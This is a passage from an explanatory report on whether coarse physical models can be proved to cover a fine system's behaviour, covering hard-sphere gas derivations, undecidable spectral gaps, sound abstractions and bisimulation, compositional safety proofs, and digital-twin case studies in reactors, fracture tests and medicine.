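where A limits the size of the solution and t is the duration. Taking the logarithm twice turns any realistic number into a tiny one. For ε = 10⁻¹⁰, which in a one-metre box is a little less than the size of an air molecule, the right side is about 1.8. An air molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, so a metre of air contains some 14 million such distances, and α is in the millions. (Bodineau and colleagues give a rougher distance of 10⁻⁵ metres, which would still mean 100,000 per metre.)

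The table shows how small the spheres would have to be for a given collision rate if A and t are 1 and "far below" means merely "below".

| Collision rate α | Largest sphere diameter, as a fraction of the box |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 3 | About 10 to the power −3,500 |
| 10 | About 10 to the power −10⁴³ |

The condition for the Navier-Stokes-Fourier equations is stricter, because the gas has to evolve for a time proportional to α, so α appears squared. The error relative to the disturbance falls only as 1/√α, so an error of 10% requires α of about 100, up to a constant factor. The exponent of the required diameter would then have about 43 million digits.

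None of this suggests that the equations fail for real air. The condition comes from the method of proof, and Deng and colleagues say that improving it seems hard with their methods. They also bound the error by ε^θ without giving a value for the positive constant θ. If θ were 0.01, the bound for ε = 10⁻¹⁰ would be 0.79, on a scale where the whole gas counts as 1. The bound applies to the total error over all positions and velocities, so the prediction could still be badly wrong in a small region.

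### When the fluid equations themselves break down

Deng and colleagues assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution for the period in question. Whether one always exists in three dimensions is an open problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling it. In 2026, several groups claimed to have done so.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal AI system that a smooth external force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. It comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said the problem "may finally have been resolved". But the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that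 a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found in October that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution.

On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no external force, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, noted a day later that they had not released a numerical calculation the proof depends on. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* adds that the proof had not yet received official recognition.

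Neither claim would contradict the hard-sphere theorem, which holds only while a smooth solution lasts. OpenAI's claim is less relevant to the theorem, because the spheres feel no external force. The November result, if correct, would mean that the derivation covers some flows only up to a certain time. After that, the spheres would keep colliding at finite speeds, because their total energy is fixed, but the coarse equations would stop giving an answer. The approximation would fail even earlier, because it requires the fluid to move much more slowly than its molecules. These breakdowns occur in carefully constructed flows, and nobody has shown that an ordinary flow comes near one. Still, a verifier who used the Navier-Stokes equations would have to prove that a smooth solution exists for the flows that matter.

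### Questions that no algorithm can answer in general

For some classes of microscopic rules, no general procedure can find the large-scale behaviour. The standard example is the spectral gap, the smallest energy that will lift a material out of its lowest-energy state. In a material without a gap, an arbitrarily small energy is enough. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no single algorithm can take the rules for a two-dimensional grid of quantum particles and decide in every case whether the grid has a gap.

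They did this by designing rules that make the ground state encode the run of a computer program. The material has either a gap of at least 1 or no gap, depending on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can decide for every material whether it has a gap. For any consistent axioms mathematicians adopt, there are also particular materials of this kind that they can prove neither to have a gap nor to lack one. Cubitt and Pérez-García later worked with Johannes Bausch and Angelo Lucia to extend the result to one-dimensional chains.

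The same construction makes renormalization uncomputable. In 2022 James Watson, Emilio Onorati and Cubitt defined a renormalization procedure for such a material, and a computer can carry out each step of it. But where the couplings end up after many steps again depends on whether the program stops. This is worse than chaos, where more accurate starting values extend the forecast, because here even exact values are not enough to predict the outcome.

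A 2026 result shows that an algorithm can bound the gap of an infinite material from above, but no general algorithm can bound it from below. An upper bound requires only evidence that some excitation needs no more than a stated energy, which a finite search can find. A positive lower bound requires ruling out any lower-energy excitation anywhere in an infinite system. An engineer who relies on the gap staying open needs the lower bound.

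These results concern infinite materials. A large enough computer could always calculate the gap for a finite piece, but no general formula gives the size at which a small piece becomes a safe guide to how a larger one behaves. The materials are also very artificial. Each particle has an enormous number of internal states, and the interactions between particles are finely adjusted to run a program. The proofs give no reason to think that steel or water behaves this way.

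A proof about one material is still possible without a method that works for all of them. In 1987 Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki proved that a particular chain of quantum spins has a gap. Similarly, programmers often prove that a given program stops, although no algorithm can do so for every program. The undecidability results rule out a universal verifier that accepts any microscopic rules, but not one built for a restricted class of materials.

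### Determined, derivable, computable

Philosophers have long disputed whether higher levels reduce to lower ones, and they sometimes mean different things by "reduce". The lower level determines a higher-level fact if the fact could not be different unless something at the lower level were different too. The fact is derivable if someone can deduce it from the lower-level laws and stated conditions. It is computable if an algorithm can produce it, ideally within a reasonable time. A fact can be determined by the lower level without being derivable from it, and can be derivable without being computable.

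| System | Determined by the lower level? | Derived from it? | Computed from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute gas of hard spheres | Yes | Yes, in a limit and while solutions stay smooth | Only for small samples |
| Flow of liquid water | Presumably | No proof yet | Only for small samples |
| Cubitt's quantum materials | Yes | Not in every case | No general algorithm |

Even if lower levels determine higher ones, a verifier cannot prove safety from that alone. A safety proof needs either a derivation with explicit numbers or a computation with a guaranteed error bound.

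Under Ernest Nagel's definition in *The Structure of Science* (1961), a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one if its laws can be derived from the lower-level laws together with bridge laws, which connect the vocabularies of the two theories. The usual example of a bridge law equates the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules' random motion. The hard-sphere theorem fits this definition well, because its density, velocity and temperature are averages over the spheres. But the derivation also requires a random starting state and a limit that no real gas reaches.

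In his 1972 essay "More is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that lower levels determine higher ones but denied that this lets anyone rebuild the world from fundamental laws. One of his examples is ammonia, whose pyramid-shaped molecule turns inside out tens of billions of times a second, so its stationary state is as symmetrical as the laws of quantum mechanics. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but stays left-handed or right-handed for as long as anyone observes it. A physicist who knew only the laws and their symmetry would not expect sugar to have a handedness.

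Batterman argues that modellers who work up from atoms or down from the continuum miss structure at intermediate scales, so they should start in the middle, with features such as grains and pores. The layered wall supports his argument, because its conductivity depends on which way the layers run, and studying the materials separately would not reveal that. A reductionist can reply that the direction of the layers is itself a fact about where the atoms are. That reply supports the claim that the positions of the atoms determine the wall's conductivity, but Batterman's point is that the atomic laws alone don't specify how the atoms are arranged.

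Other philosophers have found the same pattern in particular sciences. Mark Wilson describes how researchers use a separate model of steel for the behaviour that dominates at each scale, then correct the models against one another until their results agree, without merging them into a single description. Alisa Bokulich uses the geosciences to argue that researchers have several ways of handling the range of scales, including physical models as well as equations. Physical models can't shrink everything equally. In a river built at one hundredth of its real size, the sand would have to become fine silt, which clumps and no longer moves like sand. In biology, Sara Green and Batterman point out that a model of a growing embryo needs the forces and boundaries of the whole tissue as inputs, and a list of the embryo's molecules doesn't include these.

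Jeremy Butterfield argued in 2011 that none of this conflicts with reduction. He defines emergent behaviour as novel and robust compared with that of the parts, and shows that it can still be deduced from them. A magnet's phase transition is perfectly sharp only with infinitely many spins, but physicists can derive it from the rules for single spins, and a large finite magnet already behaves in nearly the same way. Alexander Franklin makes a similar case about universality, arguing that the facts that make a lattice's other details irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the spins and the range of their interactions, are microscopic.

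Both replies refute the claim that emergence rules out derivation, but neither provides the missing derivations. Nobody calculates the grain structure of a reactor vessel from Schrödinger's equation. Metallurgists look at samples under a microscope, and any law derived from what they see holds only for steel whose grains match those observations.

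## Can a coarse model be proved to cover everything the fine system can do?

Modellers can sometimes prove that a coarse model allows everything the fine system can do, even if they haven't derived its laws from the fine ones. Computer scientists developed methods for such proofs to check software, and later extended them to machines whose variables change continuously. Dalrymple and colleagues call a coarse model with this property a sound abstraction. In their view, the most ambitious physical world model would be a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics.

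### Moving first or abstracting first

Let f be the rule by which the fine system moves, g the rule by which the coarse model moves, and a the relation that assigns coarse descriptions to each fine state. The coarse model is sound if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "and then", and ⪯ means that everything on the left is also possible on the right. In words, moving first and then abstracting must land inside what abstracting first and then moving allows. Dalrymple and colleagues state the definition for systems that may move at random, but it is easiest to see when f and g simply list the possible next states.

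Suppose a tank loses half its water every hour and gains between 0 and 1 metre of new water. The coarse model records only whether the level is low (below 1 metre), medium (from 1 to just under 2) or high (2 or more). A low tank ends the hour somewhere between 0 and 1.5 metres, so a sound model has to allow low and medium as the next levels. A medium tank ends between 0.5 and just under 2 metres, so the model has to allow the same two levels. Neither a low nor a medium tank can become high in the model, which proves that a tank that starts below 2 metres never reaches 2 metres.

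The proof applies to the real tank because every real step has a coarse counterpart. Every real history therefore has one too, so if no coarse history reaches an unsafe state, no real history does. For this to hold, the modeller has to count a coarse state as unsafe if any fine state within it is unsafe. A coarse history that reaches an unsafe state doesn't prove that the real tank can reach one, because it may combine steps that no real tank could take one after another.

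A coarse model's accuracy on average does not prove that it covers everything the fine system can do. If all inflows and all levels below 1 metre are equally likely, a tank that is below 1 metre will still be below it an hour later 75% of the time. A model that always predicts the most likely outcome would keep that tank below 1 metre forever. A verifier using this model could then "prove" that the level never reaches 1 metre, even though a tank at 0.5 metres with the full inflow is at 1.25 metres an hour later.

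### Matching every move

The usual way to prove soundness is to find a simulation relation, a set of pairs that each match a fine state with a coarse state that looks the same to an observer. The term has nothing to do with running a simulation. Whenever the fine system can move from its state in a pair to a new state, the coarse model must have a matching move, and the two new states must also be a pair in the set.

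Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, explain why researchers use simulation relations instead of comparing whole histories. For systems with finitely many states, a computer can check a simulation relation in polynomial time, whereas comparing all possible histories takes much more computation. For most infinite systems, comparing histories is infeasible.

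A bisimulation requires every move in either model to be matched by a move in the other, so the coarse model also does nothing that the fine system can't do, and any danger found in it is real. For random systems, the equivalent is exact lumping. Under the definition in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), two states can belong to the same group if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group.

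For example, suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a 1% chance of breaking on any day, and nobody repairs them. The number of broken pumps is then an exact coarse description, because whichever pump has broken, the other still has a 1% chance of breaking each day. If one pump's chance is really 1.1%, the two states with a single broken pump no longer behave the same way, so the lumping fails. The same paper notes that bisimulation is not robust to small changes in parameters. Since measured parameters are rarely exactly equal, exact lumping is rare outside designed systems.

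### Staying within a fixed distance

Girard and Pappas relax the definition by allowing the outputs of the two models to differ by up to a distance ε. In an approximate bisimulation, whatever move either model makes, the other has a matching move that keeps their outputs within ε, however long they run.

The proof uses a certificate, a function V(x, q) of a fine state x and a coarse state q. V must be at least as large as the distance between the two states' outputs. Whenever V is at most ε, each transition in either model must also have a matching transition in the other that keeps V at most ε. All pairs with V at most ε then form an approximate bisimulation. The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that engineers use to prove that a system settles down.

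Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, turn this into a procedure for building finite models. Their systems must be incrementally stable, which means that trajectories with the same controls approach one another. With a single variable, the calculation is short. Suppose the distance between trajectories shrinks at a rate λ, and the modeller lays down a grid so that every real value is within η of a grid point. To take a coarse step, the computer runs the true equations from a grid point for a time τ, then rounds the result to a nearby grid point. With V = |x − q|, the new distance satisfies

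|x′ − q′| ≤ e^(−λτ) |x − q| + η.

If the distance is at most ε before the step, it is at most ε afterwards provided that

η ≤ ε (1 − e^(−λτ)).

For λ = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the rounding error η must be at most 0.0095. Neighbouring grid points can then be 0.019 apart, so about 53 of them cover a range of length 1. Each step adds a rounding error, but contraction shrinks the earlier error, so the total stays bounded. Shorter steps need a finer grid because the error shrinks less between roundings. With τ = 0.01, η must be at most 0.001. If the computer solves the equations with an error of up to e, the condition applies to η + e.

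Girard and colleagues applied the method to a boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by switching between two modes. Its state is a current and a voltage. Trajectories in this circuit approach each other slowly, so η had to be at most ε/145. A grid of 85 points gave a precision of 2.6, too coarse to keep the current within a band 0.4 wide. A precision of 0.026 required 642,001 states, and a computer built the model and designed a controller from it in under a minute. As long as the circuit obeys its equations, the controller provably keeps the state within the chosen region widened by 0.026 on every side.

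### When trajectories spread apart

No such permanent bound exists if trajectories spread apart. Suppose distances grow by 10.5% per step (a growth rate of 1 with τ = 0.1). Rounding errors of 0.0095 per step can then add up to more than 0.1 after 8 steps. A grid a million times finer delays this only until step 140.

Matching the states differently would not help. There are more real values than grid points, so two different fine states must share a coarse partner q. Both fine trajectories have to stay within ε of the path the coarse model takes from q, so they can never be more than 2ε apart. But if they spread exponentially, as in the error growth that limits weather forecasts, the distance between them will eventually exceed 2ε.

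Soundness alone is still possible, because a sound model only has to allow everything the fine system does. It can list many possible next states, as long as the real one is among them. For example, solutions of Lorenz's 1963 equations never leave a certain ball once they are inside it. A model with only two coarse states, inside the ball and outside it, can therefore rule out moves from inside to outside and still be sound.

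Allowing too much is called over-approximation, and it can accumulate even in a system that doesn't spread. Suppose each step rotates a disc by 45° about its centre, and a program tracks a square region centred there by enclosing it in an upright square after each step. Each enclosure is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, or one full turn, the real region is back where it started, but the program's square is 16 times as wide. After ten turns it is about a trillion times as wide. The model remains sound, but a verifier could soon prove nothing useful with it. Tilted shapes or smaller pieces would give a tighter result but require more computation.

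### The cost of a grid

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as state explosion. Dividing each of six variables into 100 intervals gives 10¹² cells, and every further variable multiplies the total by 100. In a second example, Girard and colleagues built a model with 7.7 million states and designed a controller from it in about 130 seconds. At that rate, 10¹² states would take about half a year, and the 10¹⁶ states needed for eight variables would take over 5,000 years. Computers have improved since 2008, but a hundredfold increase in speed would allow only one more variable in the same time.

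Some methods avoid the grid. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, which Stanley Bak, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson published in 2019, describes a method that handled a system with a billion variables. The method relies on linear equations, a simple set of starting states and safety conditions that involve only a few combinations of variables. Nonlinear systems are much harder. One nonlinear test problem in ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools, is a small drone with 12 variables.

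*Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) also gives a way to build the coarse model without a grid. In a contracting system the effect of the starting state fades, so the last N control choices almost determine the present state. With two choices at each step and N = 20, the coarse model has about a million states, regardless of how many variables the system has. This works best when contraction is strong. If distances shrink by only 10% per step, reducing them to 1% of their original size takes 44 steps, and there are about 2 × 10¹³ control sequences of that length.

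A neural network can also learn a small set of coarse states from data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, reports that researchers can estimate the error of such abstractions, but that the estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trains in a warehouse's main corridor and then takes a rarely used shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot never encountered the forklifts there during training.

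### Proving the parts separately

Engineers can avoid a grid over the whole system if they can prove each component safe on its own. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they assume something about a component's inputs and prove a guarantee about its outputs. Suppose a chiller keeps its water below 15 °C whenever the room is below 35 °C, and a motor stays below 120 °C whenever its cooling water is below 20 °C. If the chiller supplies the motor, the water is cold enough to keep the motor below 120 °C whenever the room is below 35 °C. If each component has three variables, each divided into 100 intervals, the two proofs cover two million cells instead of the 10¹² in a grid over the whole system, apart from the extra work of covering all permitted inputs.

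Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for such proofs. For each component, the engineer chooses a set of safe states and proves that permitted inputs never take the component out of it. The engineer must also prove that, given the wiring, the components' guarantees and the assumption about outside inputs together imply every component's assumption about its inputs. If both conditions hold, the whole system is safe.

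The rule also covers feedback. If the motor warms the room, each proof relies on the other. This isn't circular in the systems that Capucci and Myers consider, because a component's output depends only on its present state. If both components are safe now, both outputs are acceptable now, so both components are safe at the next step. The artery simulation doesn't fit this pattern as it stands, because the fluid's force depends on the wall's acceleration at the same instant.

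Under Capucci and Myers's second rule for passing between levels, any certificate for a coarse model gives one for the fine system if the coarse model reproduces the fine system's dynamics exactly. An engineer could thus use a coarse model to prove a component safe, then connect the result to certificates for other components.

They extend the method to Lyapunov functions for systems with inputs. Suppose V₁ and V₂ measure how far two components are from rest, and an outside disturbance of size u acts on the first, which in turn drives the second:

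dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + u

dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + 3V₁.

The weighted sum W = V₁ + V₂/6 works as a certificate. It satisfies dW/dt ≤ −½W + u, so the pair settles once the disturbance stops. The plain sum V₁ + V₂ fails because a large V₁ can make it rise. The connection uses up half of the decay rate, an amount Capucci and Myers call slack. Slack adds up as components are joined, and the proof works only while enough decay remains.

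Now suppose the second component also acts on the first, so that the terms in the two inequalities are g₁V₂ and g₂V₁. The combination V₁ + wV₂ decays if w lies between g₁ and 1/g₂. Such a w exists exactly when

g₁g₂ < 1.

This is a small-gain condition, like the one that makes simple iteration between two simulators converge. With g₂ = 3, the return effect g₁ must be less than one third. A system that fails the condition may still be stable, because the bounds don't account for whether the feedback opposes a disturbance or reinforces it.

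A system can also be unstable when each of its modes is stable. In the second example from Girard and colleagues, trajectories approach each other within each of two modes, but switching modes every time unit makes the trajectories spread apart. The proof requires the controller to stay in each mode for at least two time units. To enforce this, the finite model has to record the mode and the time since the last switch, which multiplies its 962,001 grid points by eight.

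The main practical difficulty is finding assumptions weak enough for the neighbouring components to satisfy but strong enough to support a proof. Capucci and Myers work through an example with two components in series and leave practical software to future work.

### Random systems

If the fine system is random, a sound coarse model can give a range for each probability instead of a single number. Suppose the hourly risk of a machine failing varies from 0.1% to 0.3% among the fine states in one coarse cell. A model that uses the average, 0.2%, predicts an 18% chance of failure within 100 hours. But a machine that stays in the worst part of the cell has a 26% chance. A verifier that takes the top of the range at every step obtains 26%, which is a sound upper bound.

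Other methods measure the distance between two random systems. *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) surveys distances that generalise lumping. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) describes how such a distance can be used to reduce a decision problem with continuous states to a finite one. Grouping states within a radius ε gives a plan whose worst-case loss is proportional to ε. This loss is in expected total reward, so a plan with a small loss could still allow a rare disaster unless the reward penalises disasters heavily enough.

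### Levels that are complete in themselves

Some coarse levels can be modelled without details from the fine one. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare these levels to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b, not on the spin of any electron in the chip. The paper defines three ways in which a coarse level can be self-contained, or "closed". This sense of "closed" differs from that of a closure formula.

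A coarse level has informational closure if knowing the fine details would not improve predictions of its future. It has causal closure if setting the coarse variables is enough to control what happens at the coarse level. To test for causal closure, Rosas and colleagues group together all fine histories that give the same forecast of the coarse future, then do the same using only coarse histories. If the two groupings make the same distinctions, the coarse past contains everything in the fine past that helps forecast the coarse future. Computational closure means that the machinery needed to predict the coarse level is a coarse-graining of the machinery needed to predict the fine one. *Emergence* (2025) proves that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both are stricter than computational closure.

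These definitions allow forecasts of the coarse level to use its past. In the Mori-Zwanzig equations, the memory term uses that past, and the noise term contains what the fine details would add. A level is therefore informationally closed if knowing the noise would not improve forecasts of that level. Rosas and colleagues connect these ideas to lumping and illustrate them with spin models, random walks on networks and neural models of memory.

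Exact closure gives a coarse model that is both accurate and sound, but near-closure does not, because the usual measure of information is an average. If one machine in a million has a hidden defect that is certain to destroy it, knowing which machines have the defect would add only about 0.00002 bits of information per machine. A coarse description that omits the defect is therefore almost perfectly closed, even though it is wrong about every machine that fails.

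### Turning an error estimate into a sound model

Any ordinary coarse model can be made sound if someone can prove that its prediction is never wrong by more than δ, for any fine state consistent with the coarse one. They can then replace the prediction with the whole range within δ of it. The smaller δ is, the more useful this range is.

The two-variable system from the section on coarse-graining shows the role of scale separation. In it, x decays at rate 1 and is pushed by a hidden variable y, which decays at rate d. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, y never exceeds 1/d. A sound model without memory can therefore allow y to take any value up to 1/d at every moment, and x after five time units is then at most 1/d + (1 − 1/d)e⁻⁵.

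| d | True value of x | Sound upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The safety specification requires x to be below 0.1. At d = 2 the sound model correctly does not certify the part, whereas the ordinary memoryless model wrongly passes it. At d = 100 the sound model proves the part safe. At d = 10 the part is safe by a wide margin, but the limit is slightly too loose to prove it.

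Homogenization sometimes comes close to giving a sound model. For the layered wall, the temperature error has a known maximum, so a band extending that far on either side of the prediction is sound. No narrow band works for the temperature gradient, because the gradient differs so much between the two materials. For most other structures, mathematicians would have to calculate the unknown constant in the theorem and bound the error at every point instead of on average. Someone would also have to check that the real material has the structure the theorem assumes.

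The theorem about colliding spheres could support at most a probabilistic guarantee, and only with an explicit upper bound on the probability of exceptions in a realistic gas. Learned closures need a worst-case bound that also covers the inputs their own errors create.

Turbulence closures are furthest from soundness because they usually come with no proved bound. However, since the product of two numbers is never larger than half the sum of their squares, the unknown shear stress divided by ρk must lie between −1 and 1. A model that allowed every value in that range would be sound on this point, but the range includes stresses of either sign and extends to more than three times the 0.3 that experimenters measure near a wall. k would still need its own bound. An engineer could narrow the range with measurements, but the result would be sound only for flows in which the stress stays within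 the measured limits.

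## How have composite models performed when decisions depended on them?

Since about 2010, engineers have called a model a digital twin if it represents one particular physical object, takes in data from that object and helps people make decisions about it. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report to US funding agencies, counts a model as a digital twin only if information flows both ways between the model and the object. The twin of an aircraft engine, for example, would use inspections after each flight to update its estimate of wear, and that estimate would help determine when mechanics replace a part.

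In their report on digital twins, the National Academies separate verification (whether a program solves its equations correctly) from validation (whether the equations represent the real world well enough for the intended use). They conclude that validation has to continue for as long as anyone uses the twin, because the physical object ages, its sensors change and the model keeps updating. The object may also enter states far from any the developers tested. Methods for judging accuracy are mature for some single-discipline models but less so for coupled ones, and coupling may create new instabilities. The committee repeatedly heard that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of success.

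The response so far has mostly been more research. Three US agencies awarded over $6 million to seven biomedical projects on digital twins (MedPath, *NSF, NIH, and FDA Support Research in Digital Twin Technology*). A mathematics institute ran a long programme on digital twins in autumn 2025 (IMSI, *Digital Twins and Personalized Medicine*, 2026). Karen Willcox, who chaired the committee, said in UT Austin's *Pioneering AI for Science* (2026) that twins already had a positive impact in energy, medicine and national security, but that "we are only at the beginning". The best evidence still comes from a handful of cases, and few of the models in them are digital twins in the full sense.

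### Starting a reactor

In 2016 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) started Watts Bar Unit 2, the first new US power reactor in two decades. CASL, a research consortium that included TVA and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, predicted the startup with a set of linked programs called VERA. *Watts Bar Nuclear Unit 2 Startup Experience*, by Godfrey and Franceschini, describes one program that computes how neutrons move through the core, another that computes the flow and temperature of the water in every channel, and a third that computes how the fuel's composition changes. The neutron and water programs exchange results repeatedly at each step. A fuel program called BISON ran separately and supplied a table of fuel temperatures, so VERA used both ways of linking levels, exchanging results during the run and passing numbers up beforehand.

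CASL recorded its predictions in a memo on 1 March 2016, almost three months before the reactor first sustained a chain reaction. Operators control the reaction partly by dissolving boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the water. The chain reaction became self-sustaining at 1,089 parts per million of boron, 17 more than VERA had predicted and within the usual acceptance limit of 50. The predicted strength of the control rods was off by 1.4% for all the rods together and by 3.4% for the least accurately predicted group.

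*Watts Bar Unit 2 Startup Results with VERA* (Godfrey, Collins and colleagues, 2017) lists a boron error of only 2 parts per million in its summary table. That figure comes from a later version of the program, which the team ran after the measurement. The blind prediction was off by 17 parts per million.

VERA did less well when the team simulated the following five months hour by hour. At several power levels, the simulated power swung between the top and bottom of the core by growing amounts, which did not happen in the real reactor. Such swings arise because fission produces xenon, which absorbs neutrons and shifts the power elsewhere. Fuel damps them by absorbing more neutrons as it heats up, and the BISON table apparently made the fuel heat up too little at high power.

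The team therefore manually raised the fuel temperatures by about 50 °C on average and 250 °C in the hottest rods. This stopped the growing swings but, as in climate tuning, made other outputs worse. The boron error at power reached 37 parts per million, compared with 7 in the restarts at zero power, and the predicted distribution of power across the core became less accurate. Godfrey and Franceschini say the cause still needs research. The false alarm was harmless here, but a table with the opposite error could have hidden a real instability.

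VERA's practical contribution was a second opinion, and no decision to start the reactor rested on it alone. Godfrey, Collins and colleagues describe its predictions as corroborating the licensed design methods, and TVA raised the power in stages, taking measurements at each. While comparing results, Westinghouse found a human error in its own calculation of control rod strength and improved its model of the neutron absorbers. A TVA manager said in OLCF's *Predictive Power* (2017) that the project had given the company accurate design predictions.

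CASL had good reason to expect success, since it had already checked VERA against twelve fuel cycles at the neighbouring Unit 1, which has much the same design. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), Westinghouse later tried a harder test, a blind prediction for the less familiar core of the first AP1000 reactors, at Sanmen in China, and found excellent agreement.

### Predicting cracks before the test

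Nobody's safety depended on the Sandia Fracture Challenges, but their results were reported less selectively, because the organisers published every team's prediction. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) describes the first, in which 13 teams had four months to predict how a notched steel plate with several holes would tear. The teams received test data on steel from the same sheet, and their methods ranged from simple engineering calculations to multi-scale simulations.

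All the teams predicted a crack path that occurred in at least one test. Nearly all also predicted the force at the first crack within the range of the measurements, but only a few predicted how far the notch had opened by then. The force was easier to predict because it barely changed as the plate approached failure. For the second crack, seven teams got the force right and one got the opening right. That team used a single-scale damage model, so the best score did not require a more detailed model of the metal's structure. Even this team missed a long stretch of the force curve between the two cracks.

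The crack could run straight from the notch to one hole or detour through another. It took the detour in nine of the first ten plates. The tenth plate, where it ran straight, was the only one with both holes positioned within machining tolerance relative to the notch. In the other nine, the metal between the notch and the detour hole was too narrow by less than a tenth of a millimetre. No team's blind prediction had varied the dimensions within the permitted tolerance, so none of the error bars covered this possibility. A safety proof that was valid for the plate as drawn could therefore have been wrong about most of the plates in the laboratory.

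The organisers supplied measured dimensions for the second challenge, but Boyce, Kramer and colleagues (2016) report new problems in *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge*. Teams applied the load at the edges of a titanium sheet inconsistently. They also needed to include the heat that rapid tearing produces, because the sheet tore in about a tenth of a second in some tests.

In the third challenge, all 21 teams correctly predicted where a crack would start in a 3D-printed steel bar and which way it would run. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2019) attributes the general improvement to more mature models and lessons from earlier rounds. The problem may also have been easier, because the bar's holes concentrated the stress so strongly that random defects in the metal hardly mattered, and every bar failed in the same way.

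Progress did not carry over fully to a new kind of failure. In *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer), five teams from within Sandia predicted how a falling punch would pierce aluminium structures. All of them underestimated the damage, so even the most pessimistic prediction would not have been a safe limit. Their estimates of the speed needed to pierce the metal varied widely but were of the right order of magnitude.

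### Virtual patients

The UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, is the best-known simulation that a regulator has accepted in place of an experiment. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and an artificial pancreas is a pump whose software sets the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. The simulator joins models of digestion, the liver, insulin and glucose in the blood, the sensor and the pump. The parameters of its 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children vary roughly as they do in real populations.

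In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted tests on these virtual patients as a substitute for animal trials of dosing software. Software that passed could proceed to supervised trials in people, but could not yet be sold. An imperfect model suits this use because a simulated fall to dangerously low blood sugar is a good reason to reject a dosing rule, even though a clean result can't rule out problems that depend on features the virtual patients lack. The first version represented low blood sugar poorly, and a 2013 update added glucagon, the hormone the body normally uses to counteract it.

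The human trials went well. In a 2019 trial led by Sue Brown, 168 people spent six months using either an automatic system based on the Virginia research or a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time their blood sugar was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automatic system and stayed at 59% without it. This is evidence that the development process as a whole worked, but the trial didn't measure how many dangerous algorithms the simulator would miss.

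The FDA has since published general guidance on simulations of medical devices. The guidance, issued in 2023, builds on an engineering standard called V&V 40, which calls for more evidence when a decision relies more heavily on the model and when a wrong decision would do more harm. A simulation that only decides what to test next therefore needs less evidence than one that replaces the last test before sale.

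### A model of one patient's heart

Doctors have used heart models more directly, to choose where to operate. In ventricular tachycardia, an electrical wave circles through damaged muscle and makes the heart beat dangerously fast. Cardiologists treat it by ablation, destroying the tissue that keeps the wave circling, but that tissue can be hard to find. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University build a model of each patient's heart from MRI scans, joining the electrical behaviour of cells to the shape of the heart and its scars. They trigger the arrhythmia in the model, then destroy different regions of virtual tissue until the arrhythmia stops.

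Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia*, compared such models with electrical measurements inside patients' hearts. The models identified 21 of the 26 zones where the electrical wave slowed.

A small trial, TWIN-VT, which the FDA allowed at a single US hospital, then used the models to guide treatment. epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026) reports that at the end of the procedure, doctors could not trigger the arrhythmia in any of the ten patients. The headline of Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* seems to refer to this result. After more than a year, eight of the ten had had no recurrence, according to *Digital Twin Hearts Improve Arrhythmia Care* (2026).

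At the usual recurrence rate of about 40%, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that eight or more out of ten patients would avoid a recurrence. The result is promising, but confirming it would take a larger trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment with or without the model.

In a randomised trial at 14 European centres, planning ablation with a "digital twin" made the procedure shorter and simpler, according to IHU Liryc's *Treatment of ventricular tachycardia* (2026). The twin is built from CT scans and seems mainly to map the heart's anatomy, so the trial is better evidence for imaging than for simulating arrhythmias.

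### Whole cells, and measurements that disagree

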